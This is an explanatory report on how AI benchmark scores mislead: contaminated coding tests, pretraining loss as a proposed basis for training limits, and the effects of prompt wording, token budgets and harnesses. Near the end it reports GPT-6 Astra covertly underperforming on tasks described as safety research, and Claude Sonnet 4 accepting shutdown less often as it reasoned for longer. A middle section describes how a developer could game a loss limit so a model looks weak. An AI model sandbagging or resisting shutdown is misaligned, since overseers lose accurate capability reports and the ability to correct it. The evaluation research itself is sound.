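Not all tests of professional work favour Claude. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they called it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is good evidence about the kind of work Epoch AI does, but weaker evidence about work in general.

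### Level, ranking and trend

OpenAI's claim that the benchmark stopped measuring progress combines several possible failures that can occur separately. Scores can be too high or too low but still rank models correctly, and they can misrank a few models but still rise as models improve.

A SWE-bench Verified score of 60% did not mean that a project could use the model's patches for 60% of its issues. METR's comparison found that scores overstated the usable share by about 24 percentage points on average. Tests that reject correct patches lower the score, and nobody has measured both errors on the same full set of items, so there is no simple correction.

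The ranking was partly wrong. METR's averages with and without GPT-5 imply these figures:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models, average | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 26% |

GPT-5 passed more tests than the average Claude model but wrote fewer patches that maintainers would accept. With 95 items, the 7-point difference in acceptance could be chance. The tests overstated the share of acceptable patches by about 38 points for GPT-5 and about 21 for the Claude models, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. The overstatement therefore varies by model, which matters when choosing between models with similar scores.

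Contamination could also change the ranking of the top models. Suppose one model solves 95% of the 418 items that OpenAI didn't find faulty and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 79%. A weaker model that solves 90% of the 418 but has memorized enough to pass half of the faulty ones would score 83%. OpenAI found signs of memorization in all three models it questioned, so this is a real risk, but its audit doesn't identify any pair of models whose order changed.

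Adjusted acceptance rose along with test scores. Test scores rose about 28 points a year, based on METR's counts and the models' release dates. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, or about 19 points a year. That difference is doubtful, because its standard error is 5.5 points, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

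The tests could also miss gains in usefulness. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of items passed rose only from 60 to 63, but METR found that code quality improved.

The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, so its data don't cover the trend after that. The audit is better evidence for the later period. The leading model scored 80.9%, less than three points below 83.6%, the highest score possible without passing a faulty item. OpenAI was right that gains in this range were poor evidence of better programming. Its statement doesn't apply to the rise from about 50% to 75%, which METR's maintainers largely confirm.

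### Goodhart's law and the benchmarks that followed

Goodhart's law predicts this kind of decline. Once developers advertised SWE-bench Verified scores, they had a reason to raise them even in ways that didn't improve the code. The timing of the decline fits this explanation, but the evidence that the incentive caused it is weaker. Models could have learned the answers from ordinary public code even if nobody had cared about the benchmark. If developers had been optimising for the tests at the expense of quality, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements should have widened clearly, but METR found only weak signs that it did.

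The next benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has longer and more realistic tasks but had a similar history. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Here too, the leading score was higher than the faults should have allowed. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was tests that checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. The other 24.7% had faults that should mostly make a task harder. A model that failed all of those could score at most 75.3%, five points below the record.

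SWE-Bench Pro shows that a benchmark can have serious faults even before developers have spent years optimizing for it. Its tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, came from programmers who were checking their own changes. Goodhart's law can make such faults more harmful, because training a model to pass flawed tests rewards it for whatever those tests happen to require. Developers may also optimize for FrontierCode, which Cognition published on 8 June 2026. Anthropic quoted a score on it the day after, when it released Claude Fable 5.

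Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with audit results, unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of items. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could cover the 418 items that OpenAI's reviewers did not mark as faulty. If a new model gained mainly on the other 82, buyers would have good reason to discount the gain.

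## Pretraining loss as a yardstick for capability

SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value because some of its tests were faulty and its answers were public. Pretraining loss avoids both problems. It measures how well a language model predicts text that was not in its training data. The text itself provides the correct answers, and a developer can keep it private. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before any later training.

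### A three-token example

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I" and gives a probability to every possible next token. We note the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, "really", then do the same for "like" and "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Here are invented figures for two models, treating each word as one token:

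| Next token | Model A, probability | Model A, −ln | Model B, probability | Model B, −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| **Average (loss)** | | **2.30** | | **1.61** |

A lower loss is better, and model B's is lower because it gave "chocolate" a higher probability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so A has a perplexity of 10 and B has a perplexity of 5. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking each token from ten equally likely ones. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity. The two always rank models in the same order.

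A model that predicts text better can also compress it better, because an efficient code stores a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. "Chocolate" would take 5.6 bits with model A and 2.6 with model B.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist bases a policy proposal on the link between pretraining loss and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. On this view, progress in compression is the best guide to progress in AI.

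OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between those two points.

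Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI concedes its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the loss curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Ord's explanation is possible but unlikely.

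Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

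Loss has advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It needs no grader, which might reject a correct answer, and it can be measured on private code, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. The experiments on saved copies of models also support using loss as a measure, because MMLU scores began to rise only once a model predicted text well enough. Loss is therefore a good measure of a base model, although the model people use is the finished one.

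### GPT-4.5 and o3

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it would encourage them to do more of another kind of training.

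Kaplan's evidence for the first objection compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so the two indices' scores are not directly comparable. The figures for four OpenAI models, as a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives them, are:

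| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index, so the two measures rank them in opposite order. The difference in loss, 0.026, is more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but indices of 130, 133 and 140.

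The main reason is reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it can't reflect anything the model learns from RL. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, but built o1 and o3 by adding a large amount of RL to an existing pretrained model.

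Lower loss still seems to help. GPT-4.5 is 10 points above GPT-4o on the index, as its lower loss would predict, while o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Loss ranks GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order because o3 gained more from later training than GPT-4.5 gained from better pretraining.

RL may not be the only reason for o3's lead, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier RL, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Pretraining loss can't measure the effects of any of these changes.

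### Which measure is right?

The index is estimated from benchmark scores, so its disagreement with loss over GPT-4.5 and o3 isn't enough to show that loss is the faulty measure. If the index's benchmarks resemble the tasks that developers use for RL, o3 will score highly on it, and a different mix of benchmarks could narrow or reverse the gap between the two models.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmarks matters here. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent RL has not focused on working under such restrictions. An index with more benchmarks of this kind might show a smaller gain for o3.

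The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is stronger evidence that loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Their losses are nearly equal, but the Oxford Martin article describes o1 as one of a group of models that made dramatic gains in solving hard mathematical problems. Loss doesn't reflect that improvement, whatever the right size of the gap.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

How much progress would a limit on loss leave untouched? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a forum post of 30 November 2026, estimated this using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version on text published after all the models' training data ended, then fitted this equation:

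index = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The index here is the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The constant b is the gain from each unit of lower loss, and c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. The fit gave c = 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models with the same pretraining loss were released a year apart, the newer would score about 7 points higher.

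Over the same period the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the result held for the leading developers, a limit that stopped loss from falling would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain, particularly because developers could then improve models only through later training and longer reasoning.

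The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but a good fit is easier to get when models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Release date also reflects everything that improved over those 18 months, so c does not measure RL alone. Restricting the data to one developer changed the estimate more than simpler checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

The share has probably also varied over time. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2's loss is close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. A limit at GPT-4's level would have slowed OpenAI very little in that period. Loss has been falling quickly since early 2026, so a limit now could have a larger effect.

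### Can developers compare their figures?

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a passage into 100 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.90, for a total loss of 90. A second model gives the passage the same probability, so its total loss is also 90, but its tokenizer produces 130 tokens. Its average loss is 90/130, or 0.69, which falls inside Pachocki's window for transformative capabilities even though the second model predicts the passage no better than the first.

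This is a practical problem because, according to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Defenders of the proposal replied that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same score. Ivanov made this kind of adjustment for the open models.

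OpenAI's own graph may need the same correction, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't account for the change. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, it raises the loss per token and could hide some progress between the two models. That would weaken the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but not the one between GPT-4.5 and o3 if both use the newer tokenizer.

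Each developer also tests on its own code. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore considers the two companies' loss levels incomparable, though their slopes can still be compared. Even comparing slopes requires some care, because loss per token depends on how the text is split. If a tokenizer split the same text into 1.3 times as many tokens, a fall of 0.156 a year would appear as 0.12.

Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text is the smaller difficulty. One critic had objected that OpenAI's test favours recent models because they train on more code. Among the open models, however, web text, code and a mixture of other material gave similar results, although individual datasets agreed less closely. A common test set would resolve this difficulty for the leading developers, but any developer with a copy could train on it. An outside evaluator could keep the text secret and run the test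 inside each company. Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing evaluators in the labs, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Gaming a limit

A developer that wants to advertise a model needs a low loss, which is hard to fake on secret text. Under a limit based on loss, the same developer would want its loss to look high, which is much easier to fake. Kaplan objects that a lab could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z.

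A subtler version would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, perhaps an unimportant formatting mark. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8. If its other predictions don't change, the model's average loss rises to 0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.89. Measured by loss, the model is now worse than GPT-4.5, and the developer could undo the change in later training.

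Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could very easily game perplexity to make a model look weak. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be trivial. Both can be right, since perplexity holds up well under ordinary pressure to improve but not when a developer wants a model to look weak. A developer could also make a model fail benchmarks on purpose. Kaplan accepts that measures like the Epoch Capabilities Index can be gamed, but thinks this would cost more than gaming perplexity.

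An inspector who could examine the training data and see which tokens had unusually high losses would probably catch crude attempts to manipulate the loss. Legitimate choices that raise the loss are harder to police. For example, a developer might train a model on less code for ordinary commercial reasons, which would raise the model's loss on code.

### Would a limit push work into reinforcement learning?

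Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, labs will scale up RL instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". RL rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour its designers did not want. Kaplan offers measurements of models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits their developers' intentions, but calls them only suggestive. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) distrusts those measurements but shares the worry because he believes more RL reliably makes alignment worse.

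The incentive is plausible, but its size is unknown. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to use as much RL as they find worthwhile. A limit would add to that incentive mainly by freeing computing power and staff, and the resulting gain in capability would depend on how quickly the returns to RL diminish. Ivanov's 52% doesn't measure that gain because it comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages.

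The objection also applies more strongly to a limit on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training computation, which is also a common basis for proposed limits. He would combine several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would still require benchmarks, so a combined limit would need correct answer keys and protection against leaked answers as well as a check on loss.

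## Answer length, computing budget and effort: scores that depend on test conditions

Measuring pretraining loss requires no instructions and no limit on answer length, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text. On a benchmark, a finished model has to write an answer, so its score also depends on how the prompt is worded, how much the model may write and what software surrounds it. If those conditions suit weaker models better, a stronger model can score lower without being worse at the task.

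### Telling large models to be brief

Scores may have moved against capability on some problems from five ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and reading. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from these benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than large ones (70 billion or more), averaging 66.1% against 41.5%.

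The large models also wrote longer answers to these problems, averaging 202 tokens against 127, and Hakim suspected that the extra elaboration introduced mistakes. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones with three different prompts. The standard prompt contained little besides the problem. The brief prompt asked for a short response, such as a solution in under 50 words, and the third asked for the answer alone.

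| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap | Median length, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and removed two-thirds of the gap. Its effect varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, standard prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
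|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

On MMLU-STEM and GSM8K, the large models overtook the small ones. Hakim takes this as proof that the standard prompt had hidden the large models' superior abilities. The two results rest on 24 problems in total, and on GSM8K a 7.7-point lead amounts to one problem out of 13.

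### Problems chosen because small models won

Hakim took one answer from each model and counted a problem as reversed when the small models led by more than 5 points. Some problems will meet that standard by chance. Suppose every model has a 70% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. With the 10 small and 11 large models that Hakim reports, the small group would lead by more than 5 points about 45% of the time, and its average lead in those cases would be about 18 points.

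Hakim's list of models actually contains 19 small models and four large ones. With those numbers, the small group would lead about 38% of the time, by an average of 26 points. The study reports a lead of 24.6 points in one place and 28.4 in another, and an appendix reports averages of 78.9% and 49.5% for what should be the same problems. About 300 such problems among the 1,485 would be enough for 115 apparent reversals, so chance could in principle account for all of them.

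The study's significance tests don't rule this out. They compare small and large models using the same answers used to select the 115 problems, so they would show a clear difference even if those problems had qualified only by chance. Hakim's contamination checks address a different issue.

The prompt experiment comes closest to a control, because a new prompt produces new answers. But if luck raised the small models' original scores and lowered the large models' scores, small models should do worse and large ones better under any new prompt. This happened under the answer-only prompt, where small models lost 15 points and large ones gained 21. Under the brief prompt, small models lost only 3 points, which Hakim reads as a sign that wordiness harms large models in particular. The same pattern would appear if the brief prompt helped models of every size, because the benefit would offset the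 small models' expected loss.

A better control would be to choose the problems using half of the models and measure the gap using the other half, much as Salaudeen and colleagues did with their classifiers. Another would be to test the brief prompt on the 715 problems that large models had won, since Hakim ran it only on the 115. Hakim acknowledges choosing the larger models for the experiment partly because they showed the effect most strongly, and calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound.

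The brief prompt also changed more than length. On multiple-choice problems, the standard prompt was just the question and the word "Answer". The grading program searched each response for a letter and marked the response wrong if it found none. The brief prompt included an instruction to give the letter and one sentence of explanation, which would help any model that had been explaining the right answer without naming its letter. ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where the gap shrank most, are both multiple choice. Hakim found that the program had read 98.5% of 200 random responses correctly, but misread answers would tend to be concentrated in the problems where large models did surprisingly badly.

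BoolQ was the one benchmark where the gap didn't shrink, which fits this explanation because BoolQ hardly tested brevity. Its standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and its "brief" prompt asked for a reason as well. Hakim instead suggests that BoolQ's reading passages require elaboration.

The study is good evidence that a small change of prompt can substantially change a large model's score, but weak evidence that large models are worse at 7.7% of ordinary problems or that long answers are the reason.

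### Longer reasoning on misleading questions

A cleaner way to study length is to vary how long one model reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, did this with nine reasoning models. They designed or chose tasks on which extra reasoning might hurt:

| Task | What the model should do | What went wrong in longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | Say how many fruits you have, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant mathematics or code | Kept returning to the irrelevant material |
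| Predicting grades | Estimate a student's grade from sleep, study hours, stress and other habits | Gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress |
| Logic puzzles | Work out from a list of clues who has which position | Tested too many possibilities and doubted sound deductions |

In one set-up, the researchers gave the model a token budget and instructed it to use the full amount, though OpenAI's models offered only low, medium and high settings. In the other, they left the reasoning length up to the model, asked each question five times, and compared the shortest attempts with the longest.

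On the counting questions with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's score fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70% to 30% when a question contained five distractors and the model chose its own reasoning length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, but it tended to apply the complicated solutions of famous paradoxes to questions that merely imitated them. One such question described the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. o3 did better when added distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

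Comparing a model's short and long attempts can't show that length causes errors, because errors may also make an attempt longer. A model that makes a false deduction early in a logic puzzle will run into contradictions and keep going. The puzzle results suggest that this happened. All nine models did worse in their longer attempts, but when the researchers set the reasoning budget, four models improved with more reasoning and the other five showed no clear trend.

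The evidence about Claude's counting errors is stronger, because accuracy also fell when the researchers controlled the token budget. The Claude models got worse on these questions even when the prompt said they didn't need to use the whole budget, which is a less artificial test than ordering a model to use thousands of tokens to add an apple to an orange.

The declines were also easy to avoid. On the grades task, the decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades. Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on GSM8K or three similar arithmetic benchmarks, and it had little effect on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, where larger models had done worse. In the forecasting study, extended reasoning barely changed the reversal at the longest horizons. The nine models are all from 2025, so current models may handle the counting questions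 better.

Gema and colleagues also asked models about attitudes relevant to safety. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted a shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. These answers measure stated preferences rather than capability, but they depend on the length of reasoning too.

### Why a token limit costs newer models more

On long tasks, the more common problem is too little computation. Benchmarks usually limit how many tokens a model may use before the test stops, and a model that runs out gets no credit for being halfway to the answer. An invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows why the limit can hurt a newer model more:

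| Tasks | Tokens needed | Older model can solve | Newer model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 short | Up to 1 million | 36 | 38 |
| 30 medium | 1 to 5 million | 10 | 27 |
| 30 long | 5 to 50 million | 0 | 18 |

With a limit of 1 million tokens, the older model scores 36% and the newer one 38%, so they look about equal. With 50 million, they score 46% and 83%. The lower limit understates the older model's ability by 10 points and the newer one's by 45.

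*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether real benchmarks behave like this. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges.

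The last two columns of the table use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models two at a time and runs from −1 to 1. Six models make 15 pairs, and a value of 0.87 means the newer model was ahead in 14 of them. "Gain per tenfold increase" is how much a model's score rises each time its tokens increase tenfold, measured between its first successes and the point where its curve flattens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit tested | Average gain, points | Release date and final score | Release date and gain per tenfold increase |
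|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 2.5 million | 50 million | not reported | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

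The last column is the better test of whether newer models gain more from extra tokens. Newer models usually have higher final scores with a large budget, but they would even if extra tokens helped every model equally. In the last column, newer models clearly gained more on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench (a test of work at a computer's command line), but not on the other three. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

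A small token limit doesn't always hold scores down. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The two programming benchmarks also gained little from a higher limit, but because their usual limits are already large. When AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the change from 1 million to 10 million tokens, rather than from the usual limits, performance on programming tasks rose by about 25%.

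The scoring rule makes these curves look better than they would in ordinary use. A run counts as a success if any submitted answer is correct, so more tokens can never lower the score, and the method can't detect the declines that Gema and colleagues found. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, particularly HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Their conclusions about larger budgets held under all three rules.

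Token limits also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking challenges, here meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A horizon that seemed to double every five months under the lower limit would therefore double about every three months under the higher one.

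This happens because, as in the invented example, tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets don't remove every reversal. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. Some of those reversals will be due to chance, because the models made only a handful of attempts at each task.

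### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 places models in interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, or scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter for OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9%. The standard run used maximum reasoning effort, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, so a low effort setting doesn't explain the gap.

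OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the higher figure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes that figure to the harness. The 37-point difference comes from the set-up, but the lower score also depends on a set-up. A model that scores 62.7% with the standard harness may be poor at exploring unfamiliar puzzles, or it may explore them well but struggle to keep notes the way this harness requires.

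*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the adapted score, already near the maximum, rose by 0.1. The adapted test better shows what GPT-6 Astra could do, but the standard test better measures the improvement since. The choice of set-up can also decide which model ranks higher. A rival that scored 80% on the standard set-up would beat GPT-6.2 Astra there and could still trail its adapted score by 20 points.

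A low score can also reflect a model's lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, unlike an earlier model, completed less of some coding tasks when the instructions described them as safety research.

### Typical use or best performance?

The right test conditions depend on the claim. Before claiming that a model can't do something, an evaluator should try to get its best performance, since a failure under a tight limit shows only that the model can't do the task within that limit. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can choose the conditions. Large budgets are also fairly cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, hacking attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

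Someone choosing a model for everyday work needs to know how it performs under ordinary conditions. If a large model answers a plain question correctly only when told to be brief, most people who ask that question will get the wrong answer, because few will add that instruction. The failure matters to them, even though it is weak evidence of the most the model can do.

A definition of "best performance" also needs to limit outside help. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a model can run tests on its own code, but not for questions nobody can answer yet. Counting the best of several attempts has the same problem. On HealthBench, splitting the budget among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from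 50% to 78%, but a patient with ten different answers would still have to work out which one to trust.

Cost per success is a compromise between the two standards. Irregular, a company that ran hacking tests alongside AISI, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. A buyer can compare that with the cost of having a person do the work, and a security analyst can consider whether an attacker would pay it.

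McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same rules and across the same wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. The curve is better than a single score, but models with the same token limit can still cost different amounts to run because developers charge different prices per token. Using the same rules can also favour a model whose developer trained it with similar software, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. Publishing each model's score on a common set-up beside its score on the developer's preferred set-up would let readers compare the two.

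Readers often can't tell what conditions a score was measured under. McFadyen and colleagues collected results for the benchmarks they studied from 61 published sources, including research papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these sources, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many answers a model could submit.

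## Fifty-six benchmarks examined: how to check what a benchmark measures

Checking which skill a score measures requires a definition of that skill, even when we know the prompt and token limit behind the score. Many benchmarks lack a definition that researchers agree on.

### What designers say they measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 78.2% defined the skill or behaviour they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" usually are, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

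About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, though an argument that its design captured what users want could count as evidence. At least 27% used items chosen partly because they were easy to obtain, while 17.1% used some items sampled at random from a defined set of tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The review makes eight recommendations. The most relevant here is to measure only the intended skill. For instance, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its designers should test format-following separately and let models retry. Bean and colleagues also recommend scoring the components of a broad skill separately, choosing items that represent the whole task, and reporting how scores on a revised benchmark differ from those on the original.

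### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different skills. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

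Suppose we test reasoning and knowledge, each with one multiple-choice test and one written test. If the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.4 with the knowledge tests, both checks succeed. If instead the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.8 and the two reasoning tests at only 0.4, the scores reflect the format more than the skill.

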